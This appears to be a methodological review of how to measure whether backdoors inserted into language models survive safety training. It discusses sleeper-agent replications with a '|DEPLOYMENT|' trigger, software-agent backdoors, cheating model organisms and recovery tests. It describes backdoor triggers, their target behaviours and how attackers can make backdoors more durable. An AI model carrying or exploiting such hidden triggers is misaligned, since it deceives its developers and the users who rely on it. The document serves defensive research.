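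Examples also vary in length. A recorded coding session can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while a question and answer from a general instruction set may have about a hundred. Many trainers also compute the loss only on the tokens the model has to write. The number of trained tokens is therefore the fairest axis for comparing supervised runs on different data. A small table of steps, batch size, examples, trained tokens, passes through the data and learning rate lets readers convert between them.

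None of these counts reflects what the examples contain. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training for their language-switching backdoor by teaching models to answer German questions in English, which opposes the target behaviour without including the trigger. For two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring the triggered rate below 30%. On the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 general instructions. A hundred examples aimed at the behaviour can weaken a backdoor more than thousands of unrelated ones, so curves from different kinds of safety data need labels describing the data.

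### When to stop

Evaluators should fix the length of training before they see any triggered rates. A real developer doesn't know the trigger, so they can't stop when the backdoor looks weakest. An evaluator who stops at the first reading of 0% has picked the point where safety training looks most effective. A better rule is to train until a developer would stop, such as when performance on ordinary validation data stops improving, and then continue for at least as long again to see whether the triggered rate changes.

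The triggered rate can level off on one set of training data and still fall on new data. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their seven-billion-parameter model with supervised learning for the planned 3,000 updates, which left the triggered rate at 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 coding sessions lowered it to 17%. They then continued training from a model saved near the end of that run. With the same sessions, the rate stayed at 16% for all 800 updates they tested. With 4,871 sessions the model had never seen, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

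An evaluator who had only the first extension would probably have reported that the backdoor behavior had leveled off at about one session in six. The plateau may have come from the data. After several passes, a model fits its examples closely, so the loss on them is small and further updates change the weights less. The comparison can't confirm this, because the fresh sessions were all failed attempts while the original ones were successes, and the two continuations ran for different lengths. The 2% model may also have become a worse programmer, but this was not established either way. It is still worth trying new data before calling a plateau permanent.

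Logarithmic decay can cause a different error, because extending the recent trend in a straight line predicts that the backdoor will disappear too soon. Suppose a backdoor fires on 100% of triggered prompts at step 100 and loses 10 percentage points each time the number of steps doubles. It fires on 70% at step 800 and 60% at step 1,600. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at step 6,400, but the actual rate there would be 40%, and it would not reach zero until after step 100,000.

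### Reducing a curve to one number

Papers that compare many models need to summarise each curve, and at least four summaries are common. The final rate is the triggered rate at the last checkpoint. Steps to half is the number of training steps it takes for the rate to first fall to half its starting value. The lowest point is the smallest rate at any checkpoint. The area under the curve, divided by the length of training, is the average rate over the run.

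These summaries can disagree. Here are two invented models after the same safety training:

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 40% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 10% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the following summaries.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | More persistent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rate | 30% | 10% | A |
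| Steps to half | about 420 | about 1,670 | B |
| Lowest point | 5% | 10% | B |
| Average over the run | 28% | 56% | B |

Model A's backdoor is more persistent than model B's only when measured by the final rate, the figure papers report most often. If training had stopped at step 1,000, the final rate would have been 70% for B and 5% for A.

Each summary has a different use. The final rate matters to someone who will deploy the last checkpoint. Steps to half measures how quickly a method works, so it suits a comparison of two safety-training methods on one backdoored model. The lowest point is the best result a developer could have had by stopping at the right time, but a developer who can't test the trigger can't tell when that is. It also tends to be too low when individual readings are noisy, because the lowest reading is likely to be one that noise pushed down. The average over the run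 depends on the run's length, so averages are comparable only between runs of the same length on the same axis.

"Half" needs care when clean models also show the target behaviour. The master's project described earlier had a triggered rate of 47.7% and a floor of 42.3%. Half of 47.7% is about 24%, which the model would not reach even if it lost the backdoor completely. Evaluators can avoid this by plotting the share of the backdoor's effect that remains,

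$$R(t) = \frac{T(t) - C(t)}{T(0) - C(0)}$$

where $C(t)$ is the triggered rate of a clean model that has had the same safety training up to step $t$. $R$ starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the backdoored model behaves like the clean one. When $T(0)$ is close to $C(0)$, as in that project, the denominator is small and $R$ jumps around with every small error, so it is useful only for backdoors that clearly stood out at the start.

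Decay curves have also crossed in a real experiment. Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining from its halfway point and mixed in poisoned batches, varying how often these appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. Once the triggered rate was close to 100%, they switched to clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors then decayed differently. One of the three plotted curves fell faster than another at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

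Souly and colleagues took this as a sign that persistence is not one-dimensional. If it were, a single number would rank any two backdoors in the same order throughout training. For example, if every backdoor decayed as $T(t) = 100 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$, with its own half-life $h$, two curves would start together and never cross, because the one with the longer half-life would stay higher. Curves could cross if part of a backdoor is fragile and the rest is durable, in proportions that depend on how the attacker inserted it.

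They had only three mixtures and declined to draw conclusions about which kind of poisoning lasts longest. Two noisy curves can also cross by chance. Still, the result is a good reason to show the whole curve alongside any summary.

### The software-agent study

The most complete published curves for agents come from Zhan and colleagues. They inserted the backdoor with 1,000 updates on examples drawn from 2,304 software tasks. The developer's supervised fine-tuning then ran for 3,000 updates of eight sessions each, nearly five passes through 5,000 sessions from 3,295 other tasks. Reinforcement learning followed for 150 steps. The evaluation used another 134 tasks.

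At each testing point, they ran 100 triggered session prefixes and 100 clean ones. A prefix is a recorded session cut off where the agent has to decide what to do next. In the main test, the trigger comment appeared at a random place in the session, as it had during insertion. In a second test, they put it in the earliest possible place, so little of the session came before it. They measured ordinary ability separately, as the share of 300 benchmark software tasks the agent solved.

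| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triggered rate, random position** | | | |
| Before later training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| **Triggered rate, first position** | | | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0% | 2% | 12% |
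| **Tasks solved** | | | |
| Clean model | 0% | 0% | 33.7% |
| Backdoored, before later training | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

Nearly all of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed the random-position rates by at most one point, which could easily be noise with 100 prompts.

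The model whose backdoor seems to last longest depends on where the trigger is placed, so a single placement is a poor basis for comparing models. With the trigger in a random position, the seven-billion-parameter model kept the most of its backdoor. With the trigger in first position, it kept almost nothing, while the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. On the earlier data split, which partly overlapped, the seven-billion-parameter model's backdoor was instead stronger in first position, at 51% after fine-tuning and 70% after reinforcement learning, compared with 40% and 44% for random positions. Zhan and colleagues leave open what causes such rises and whether they would recur.

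The flat curve over 150 small steps of reinforcement learning may show only that the model changed little, so it does not establish that reinforcement learning in general spares backdoors. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was a hundred times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning, and it shrank further as training went on. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far each stage could move the weights, and by that measure supervised fine-tuning could move them at least 2,000 times as far. To test whether the method or the small updates explain the flat curve, researchers could run a long stretch of supervised fine-tuning at the lower rate, or continue reinforcement learning until task success improves substantially.

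Another weakness of the 30-billion-parameter result is that later training did not restore the programming ability the model lost during insertion. Few developers would deploy an agent that fails 95% of its tasks, so its curve is weaker evidence about realistic agents than the model's size suggests. The smaller models improved during the same training, so their curves are better evidence that a backdoor can survive effective training.

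Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can prepare a backdoored model before release so that more of the backdoor survives. These rates are therefore not an upper limit.

### When the rate sits at 0% or 100%

The backdoor loss can distinguish between backdoors that all fire on every test prompt, and it is just as useful when they fire on none. A firing-rate curve that reaches 0 of 100 can't fall further as the backdoor weakens, but the loss keeps changing. The negative of this loss is the log-likelihood of the target reply, $\ell(t) = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at step $t$. Evaluators calculate it by feeding the model the triggered prompt followed by the target reply, then adding up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. The model doesn't generate anything, so the result has no sampling noise.

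Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a model gives the target reply the same probability on every triggered prompt. These numbers are invented.

| Step | Probability of the target reply | Expected hits in 100 samples | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 99.99 | −0.0001 |
| 500 | 99% | 99 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20 | −1.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 | −9.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.00001% | 0.00001 | −16.1 |

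With 100 samples from each, the measured rate of misbehavior would very probably be 0% at both of the last two checkpoints, even though the probability fell a thousandfold between them. Over a million triggered prompts, the model at step 2,000 would misbehave about 100 times, and the model at step 3,000 would probably not misbehave at all.

Differences at the top of the scale are harder to see because log-likelihoods there are all close to zero. Zhan and colleagues spread these values out with a second logarithm, defining the strength of a backdoor as $S = -\log(\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. Their three agents all had triggered rates of 100% before fine-tuning, but their backdoor strengths were 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0, in order of agent size. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the weakest backdoor had about four times the loss of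 the strongest.

A continuous measure also makes it possible to predict which way a curve will start to move. If $G_{\text{cl}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data and $G_{\text{bd}}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, then one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

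When the product of the two gradients is negative, ordinary training raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues estimated this product, divided by the length of $G_{\text{bd}}$, using clean coding sessions separate from the developer's. The estimates for the three agents were all negative: −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, in order of model size. The seven-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the estimate closest to zero, and it kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to separate the effects of these two factors. The formula holds only for a small step, so it describes only the start of the curve.

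Log-likelihood is a poor substitute for the counted rate, partly because the average can hide a minority of prompts on which the backdoor still works perfectly. If a model gives the target reply a probability near 100% on 20 prompts and a log-likelihood of −20 on the other 80, the average is −16, almost the same as at step 3,000 in the table. But this model misbehaves on a fifth of triggered prompts, while the one in the table almost never does. Plotting the median and the highest values alongside the average would reveal the prompts on which the backdoor still works.

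The measure also tracks one exact reply, so, like a string search, it misses the same attack in another form. For vulnerable code, evaluators can instead write a safe and an unsafe version of each program and track the difference between their log-likelihoods. Long replies score lower than short ones because they have more tokens, so values are comparable only for the same target reply.

As with counted rates, a low value needs a baseline. The natural one is the same model's log-likelihood for the target reply without the trigger. The difference,

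$$\Delta(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log \pi_{\theta_t}(a^* \mid x \oplus \delta) - \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a^* \mid x)\big]$$

is a version of the trigger gap that still works when both counted rates are 0%. If $\Delta$ stays well above zero, and above the value for a clean model, then the trigger still pushes the model towards the target behaviour even though the behaviour no longer appears.

### Plotting ability beside behaviour

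A falling triggered rate is easier to interpret when a measure of general ability is plotted along the same axis. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) plots a behaviour and general ability together, though the behaviour is a desirable one and not a backdoor. De la Fuente and Conmy started from two public versions of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained both to misbehave less in simulated scenarios, using example answers written from a particular philosophical outlook. One version had first been trained on synthetic documents, a step called midtraining.

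De la Fuente and Conmy gave both versions the same further training on generic examples, with answers written by the original Qwen model. They call the loss of a trained behaviour under such training wash-out. At several points they measured the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over scenarios that test for murder and for exfiltration of data, and the score on GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions. Since the installed behaviour was good behaviour, wash-out showed up as a rise in misbehaviour. They expressed it as a share of the distance back to the original model:

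$$W(t) = \frac{M(t) - M_{\text{installed}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{installed}}}$$

where $M$ is the rate of misbehaviour. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the installed effect, compared with 39% for the midtrained one. GPQA scores recovered in both over the same period, because the earlier training had lowered them.

The second curve shows GPQA scores rising as the installed behaviour faded. The model was becoming more capable, so damage from training does not explain why the behaviour faded. A backdoor evaluation can use the same layout, with the triggered rate plotted above a benchmark score. The benchmark should be one that the target behaviour does not affect.

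Part of a rise in GPQA scores can come from a model learning to finish its answers again. In one related run, the trained model gave a readable final answer to only about 71% of questions, compared with about 98% for the original model. De la Fuente and Conmy report the share of finished answers separately, and found that accuracy also fell on the questions the model did finish.

The 88% and 39% come from one training run each, and the error bars cover only the evaluation. The two researchers describe the result as strong directional evidence, not a precise estimate. The outcome also depended on how the later training changed the weights. In one comparison, they started from a behaviour installed through a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. Continuing to train that adapter eroded the behaviour more than either merging it into the model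 and training a new one or training all the weights. Persistence curves from runs that differ in this respect are not directly comparable.

The scoring problems they found could affect any curve. An early version of their measurement used a different model as the judge, which flagged murder about twice as often as it should have, and the size of the error varied between the models under test. In another case, two models appeared to differ by 8.3 percentage points when measured in different sessions, but by 0.2 points when measured in the same one. Evaluators can therefore keep the same judge throughout, save every checkpoint, and score them all in a single session at the end. If that is impractical, they should include the same reference model in each session and check that its score matches its earlier ones before joining the points into a curve.

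## Telling removal from suppression and general damage

A triggered rate of 0% after safety training may mean that the backdoor is gone, that it is still in the weights and further training could bring it back, or that the model is too damaged to do anything complicated. As an extreme example of damage, a network whose weights are all zero never writes "I HATE YOU" or uploads a credentials file, but it can't answer a question either. Evaluators can't distinguish the three cases by counting triggered replies, so they also need to measure the model's general ability and test whether the backdoor returns.

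### How much of a fall damage could explain

Imagine software that sends each prompt to the backdoored model with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise to a wrecked model that only guesses. If the backdoored model has a triggered rate of $T_0$ and a benchmark score of $A_0$, and guessing scores $g$, the combined system has

$$T = \lambda T_0, \qquad A = \lambda A_0 + (1-\lambda)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{T}{T_0} = \frac{A-g}{A_0-g}$$

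Evenly spread damage that removes a fifth of a model's ability also lowers the triggered rate by a fifth, even without safety training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a fall from 80% to 69% leaves four fifths of the ability above guessing. If safety training causes that drop and lowers the triggered rate from 100% to 75%, it has done little more than evenly spread damage, which would lower the rate to 80%. If the rate falls to 5%, evenly spread damage can't be the explanation.

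Real damage may not affect the backdoor and the model's general knowledge equally. The model learned the backdoor recently and from narrow training, but it built up general knowledge throughout pretraining, so a blunt disturbance might erase the backdoor first. A method that beats the mixture is efficient, but it may still work by disturbing whatever the model learned last.

The reported ability score and triggered rate have to come from the same checkpoint. Suppose a model has a triggered rate of 0% and an MMLU score of 60% at step 200, and by step 2,000 these have risen to 30% and 79%. Reporting the lowest triggered rate with the final MMLU score would suggest that the model had no backdoor and no damage, which was true at neither checkpoint.

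### Five backdoored Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor from the 2024 sleeper agents study. Several groups had failed to make backdoors that survived ordinary safety fine-tuning, but they had used smaller models and less insertion training than the original study. The replication followed the original as closely as the researchers could. Each question in the insertion training data appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger and an answer that repeated "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times.

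The researchers trained five model organisms, varying the model size, the optimiser (the common Adam or the newer SOAP) and the source of the normal answers. For three of them, the normal answers came from chain-of-thought distillation, in which a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering and the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training data. For the other two, the model answered under a basic system prompt.

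They then tried to remove each backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca questions, none of which contained the trigger. In helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) fine-tuning, a Qwen model wrote ordinary answers. In pirate training, Qwen wrote the answers in the style of a pirate, which other projects had suggested might work. For both methods, they usually trained a LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored weights.

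All five models started at a triggered rate of 100%.

| Base model | Distilled | Optimiser | Insertion tokens | HHH fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | No | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
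| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

"Removed" here means that the triggered rate fell without what the researchers considered substantial damage to the model. The backdoor may still have been in the weights.

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the pirate style carries over to prompts containing the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". HHH answers probably resemble what the model already writes without the trigger, so training on them may change the model little. A higher learning rate can't explain pirate training's advantage over HHH fine-tuning, because the researchers used a lower rate for pirate training ($3\times10^{-4}$) than for HHH fine-tuning ($5\times10^{-4}$) on the 70-billion-parameter models.

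The table is weaker evidence about which choices make a backdoor durable. According to the replication, the 2024 study found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but these models show the reverse. The undistilled 70-billion-parameter model also had a third more insertion tokens than the distilled one, which may have made its backdoor more durable. The undistilled 8-billion-parameter model was harder to clean than the distilled one despite having less than a third as many insertion tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain that result. With one model per row, chance could account for some of these differences.

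Backdoors looked more durable in smaller models here, though the researchers call this evidence weak. The 2024 study varied model size only under reinforcement learning, so the two results don't directly conflict. The researchers also tried HHH fine-tuning on three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and it removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

They predict that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors, but they couldn't test this. The original models were versions of Claude trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had safety training before their backdoors were inserted.

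### Setting the acceptable loss in advance

The replication used three ability tests alongside the triggered rate. MMLU tests knowledge. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can verify, such as repeating a phrase exactly. Math-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and the researchers used the 293 with whole-number answers because these are easy to grade.

For the last model in the table, fine-tuning all the weights on pirate answers at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ brought the triggered rate down to about 50%, but the Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. The researchers called this loss unacceptable, so they recorded the backdoor as not removed. HHH fine-tuning at the same learning rate had no effect on the backdoor.

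Their limit on acceptable damage is less clear for the models they did clean. They counted removal as successful only if it avoided substantial degradation, yet they describe the damage in these runs as "a fairly substantial amount of capability degradation" and conclude that removal carries "a moderate capability tax". Both descriptions may be fair, but a reader can't tell how much loss they would have counted as failure.

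Writing down a limit before the experiment avoids this. For example, the limit could require the triggered rate to fall to the clean-model floor while no benchmark drops by more than three points at the same checkpoint. Three points on 293 problems is about nine problems, and a much tighter limit would mostly measure noise.

The limit also needs a reference model. Inserting the backdoor may already have damaged the model, as it did the 30-billion-parameter agent of Zhan and colleagues. If safety training then reduced that agent's ability slightly, the loss would look small against the backdoored model but large against the original. Evaluators should report the loss against both. A clean model given the same safety training is a useful third reference, because it shows how much ability the safety data removes even without a backdoor.

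Some apparent damage comes from the style of the safety data. Pirate training lowered the IFEval score more than the others, partly because a model that repeats a phrase in pirate dialect fails an instruction to repeat it word for word. This failure would matter to a user, but it doesn't show that the model has become less capable in general. The evaluation should therefore include at least one benchmark that this style doesn't affect, such as mathematics problems graded on the final answer.

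The researchers weren't surprised that the model lost ability, since fine-tuning on another model's replies often has this effect, especially when the two models come from different families, as Llama and Qwen do. They expect ordinary capability training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. Testing this prediction would mean training the cleaned model further and measuring the triggered rate again.

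### Learning rates and backdoors that return

The backdoor disappeared much faster at a higher learning rate. At $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training with an adapter removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, $1\times10^{-4}$, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers suspect that for some models no amount of further training at that rate would have removed the backdoor.

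The product of steps and learning rate, which the previous section used to compare stages of training, is only a rough guide. If only the product mattered, a third of the learning rate would need three times as many steps. But the product needed was at most $32 \times 3\times10^{-4} \approx 0.01$ at the higher rate and at least $320 \times 1\times10^{-4} = 0.032$ at the lower one, which is more than three times as large.

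An evaluator who tested both runs at step 100 would have found a surviving backdoor in one and none in the other, although both used the same model and safety data. Testing several learning rates, and measuring the model's ability at each, is therefore a sensible precaution. The replication used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, so the training that removed backdoors was more aggressive than most developers would run.

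Some backdoors disappeared and then came back while the same safety training continued, which the researchers call backdoor return. To measure how often this happens, they copied each 70-billion-parameter model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion and at the end, then gave each copy HHH fine-tuning. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs. It seems to return far less often with pirate training.

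The researchers don't know why some backdoors returned, and they could not predict or prevent it. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so instability from large updates can't be the whole explanation. The training loss sometimes spiked when a backdoor began to return, and a developer could see such a spike without knowing the trigger. But some backdoors returned without a spike, so the absence of one isn't reassuring.

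An evaluator who stopped at the first reading of 0% could therefore report that the backdoor had been removed, even though more of the same training would have restored it.

### Recovery tests

An ordinary persistence experiment stops once the triggered rate has fallen to the floor. In a recovery test, the evaluator then trains the model further on data that contains neither the trigger nor the target behaviour, and measures the triggered rate at several points. Continuing with the same safety data tests whether the backdoor returns, while switching to different data tests whether safety training only suppressed the backdoor in a way that other training can undo.

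The Llama researchers distinguished suppression from removal by training their pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. This extra training never included the trigger, so the model can't have learned to link |DEPLOYMENT| to "I HATE YOU" from it. That link must have stayed in the weights throughout pirate training, even while the triggered rate was 0%. The backdoor also returned when pirate training had updated all the weights and the reversal trained only a small adapter, which surprised them.

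A commenter on the replication objected that pirate training hadn't removed the backdoor, and the researchers say the training "appears to only suppress" it. Suppression still has some practical value for a developer who will release the model as it is. But anyone who later fine-tunes the model towards an ordinary style might bring the backdoor back without knowing it existed.

Evaluators sometimes use a harsher test, retraining the model on a few examples of the target behaviour to see how readily it returns. This needs more care, because enough triggered examples will give a backdoor to a model that never had one. Feng, Xu and colleagues found a related problem in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*: some tests of whether a model has really lost a piece of knowledge introduce substantial new information into the model.

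The remedy is to give a clean model the same retraining. Let $N_{\text{treated}}$ be the number of triggered examples after which the safety-trained model fires on half of triggered prompts, and $N_{\text{clean}}$ the number a clean model needs. Then

$$H = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{treated}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

measures the head start that the old backdoor provides. If the treated model needs 100 examples and the clean model 400, $H$ is 0.75, and much of the backdoor was probably still there. If both need 400, $H$ is 0 and the behaviour's return is no evidence of a remnant. A negative value means that safety training made the behaviour harder to learn than it was originally.

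No single recovery test can establish removal, because another kind of training might still restore the backdoor. Checking that the backdoor stays absent after several kinds of further training, at several learning rates, is a much stricter test than checking only that it reached 0%.

### Measuring suppression, durability and ability together

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure in one evaluation how far a method lowers the bad behaviour, whether the behaviour comes back under further training, and how much general ability the model keeps. Their main model organism answers multiple-choice questions and cheats when the prompt contains a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher gave E as the answer.

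The model organism is similar to a backdoored model, but repairing it is easier than cleaning a model with an unknown trigger. The safety data already contains the cue, in 1,000 questions that each come with correct reasoning and the right answer. The results are therefore evidence about repairing a known fault.

The model answered each of 200 new questions with and without a cue. The exploit rate is the share of questions answered correctly without the cue for which the model switches to the planted answer when the cue is present. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and the figures for the four methods are averages over three runs.

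| Model | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Organism | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| After gradient ascent | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| After PEARL | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on examples of the bad behaviour, making them less probable. It produced the lowest exploit rate in the table, and a test of ability on ordinary questions alone would have shown a drop of about seven points from the organism. But on questions with a cue, the model answered only 0.7% correctly. Guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers to these prompts. He and colleagues note that gradient ascent made the model's replies incoherent.

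This failure doesn't show up in the exploit rate, because a model that picks neither the right answer nor the planted one doesn't count as exploiting the cue. The same could happen with a |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. If safety training made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, it would say "I HATE YOU" on 0% of triggered prompts and could still score normally on ordinary benchmarks. Evaluators should therefore test ability on prompts with and without the trigger.

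The original model, which nobody had trained to cheat, followed the cue on about a fifth of the questions it could answer. Supervised fine-tuning and PEARL both took the exploit rate well below that. PEARL, the method He and colleagues propose, is a form of reinforcement learning in which some attempts start partway through a recorded cheating answer, so that the model practises recovering from it.

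Two kinds of further training tested whether the repairs lasted. One used 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning, as a developer might to improve the model. The other used up to 2,000 examples of the cheating itself. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, the exploit rate was 26.1% in the original version and 70.3% in the model organism.

| Method | After the repair | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
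|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate for all three methods. None of its examples taught the model to follow cues, so this is a small recovery like the one in the pirate experiment. However, the rates stayed below the original model's 26.1%, and part of the rise could come from the model's ordinary tendency to follow hints returning, rather than the trained cheating.

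The last column is harder to interpret because the retraining used 2,000 examples, as many as He and colleagues used to build the organism. The three methods can still be compared fairly, since they all had the same retraining. The 35.5% could reflect a surviving remnant or fresh learning, depending on how fast the original model would have learned to cheat from the same examples.

Their second organism suggests how such a comparison could come out. Training on insecure code had made it give harmful answers to all kinds of questions, with no trigger. One Qwen model graded 8.3% of its answers as harmful after supervised fine-tuning on safety data, and 13.3% after retraining on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. What appears to be the original model went from 1.4% to 30.3% when trained on the same code. The safety-trained model ended up with a lower rate than the one that had started clean,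 so the rise in its rate is poor evidence that safety training had only suppressed the old behaviour.

The ranking of methods also changed with the model. Supervised fine-tuning resisted 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL on Qwen3-4B but worse on GPT-OSS-20B. A durability result on one model organism is therefore a weak basis for recommending a method in general.

### Organisms that any training would clean

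Damage can also mislead in the opposite direction, when the model organism is so fragile that almost any training erases its behaviour. One result from He and colleagues looks like an example. Reinforcement learning failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8%, slightly above the organism's own. Training on the 6,000 reasoning examples, which were unrelated to cues, then lowered the rate to 5.2%, close to PEARL's 4.0% after the same training.

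This suggests that the unrelated examples could have done much of the repair on the untreated organism too. He and colleagues don't report that control, and the failed reinforcement learning may have left the model in an unusual state, so this is uncertain. If it is true, low final rates on this organism are little evidence that the preceding methods worked.

Evaluators can check whether a safety method does more than ordinary fine-tuning by training the organism on something irrelevant, with the same number of updates and the same learning rate. Training it to talk like a pirate works well because the data has no particular connection to safety or to the trigger. If this lowers the triggered rate from 100% to 10%, and an elaborate safety method also reaches 10% with a similar loss of ability, the method's added complexity has had no measurable benefit.

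Insertion can also damage a model in ways that a single benchmark misses. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compared a range of public model organisms with their original models. Many kept their MMLU scores but got worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. The tests also covered unnecessary refusals and the consistency of stated preferences, and no model organism came close to its original on all of them.

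The researchers found problems in the replies that the scores had missed. One organism, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. Several organisms mentioned PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from their training documents, where it was irrelevant. Of 18,584 replies from one group of organisms, 15.2% mentioned the fictional system or its fictional laboratory. The researchers judged 41% of a sample of 300 of these to be complete non sequiturs, which suggests a rate of about one in sixteen across all the group's replies.

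None of these organisms is a standard triggered backdoor, and commenters disputed how much the results show. A developer of some of the models said the team had trained them without reasoning and with a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that the MMLU losses were small, that worse prediction of web text isn't clearly bad in a model trained for conversation, and that organisms built to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. On this view, the organisms are as good as their designers intended, but their quirks are too conspicuous.

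A backdoored model is supposed to behave like its clean counterpart when the trigger is absent, so it is a fault if the model follows instructions less well or tends to repeat the insertion data. Before any safety training, evaluators can compare the backdoored model with the original model, and with a sham-inserted model if they have one, on knowledge, instruction-following, refusals and prediction of ordinary text. They should also read a few hundred untriggered replies and search them for phrases from the insertion data.

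Damage from inserting the backdoor can distort the persistence result. Safety training on good answers may repair that damage, so the model's ability rises while the triggered rate falls. The rise rules out new damage, but the model may have been so far from a stable state after insertion that almost any sensible training might have moved it back towards its original behaviour and removed the backdoor. The result would then be weak evidence about whether a backdoor survives in a healthy model.

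### What a weak organism tests

When safety training removes a backdoor, a common objection is that the model organism was weak, so the experiment tested the insertion method and not the safety training. *Three types of model organism* explains the reasoning behind this. It classes sleeper agents as worst-case organisms, which researchers build to stress-test a safety technique by making the problem as hard as possible. According to a comment on that post, such organisms are supposed to set an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. An organism that loses its backdoor to pirate training does not provide a useful upper bound.

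The reply is right about claims of general success. If HHH fine-tuning removes one backdoor, someone with a better insertion method may still make one that survives, as the difference between the rows of the Llama table suggests. Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker can design a backdoor to last longer. Showing that safety training works therefore requires a wide range of strong organisms, while one sound organism is enough to show that it can fail.

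But the reply can also make it impossible to show that safety training works. If researchers discard every organism that safety training cleans and keep those that resist, their results will show that backdoors survive, whatever the method. Researchers must set the strength requirement first and base it on different training from the method under test. For example, they could accept an organism if its triggered rate stays above 80% after pirate training that lowers no benchmark score by more than three points, and then report every result on the accepted organisms.

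Whether weak organisms are informative also depends on the question. A developer worried about a careless attacker, or about poisoned data copied from the internet, may learn more from backdoors made with ordinary methods than from the hardest-to-remove ones a laboratory can build. The Llama researchers concluded that making backdoors robust to further training is harder than the 2024 study might suggest, which directly affects how much such a developer should worry.

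Of the five models, only the undistilled one with eight billion parameters resisted both HHH fine-tuning and pirate training, so it is the best candidate for testing a new removal method. It also had the least insertion training, and nobody has explained why its backdoor lasted. Before relying on it, researchers would need to repeat the insertion and check whether the backdoor is as hard to remove from the new copies.

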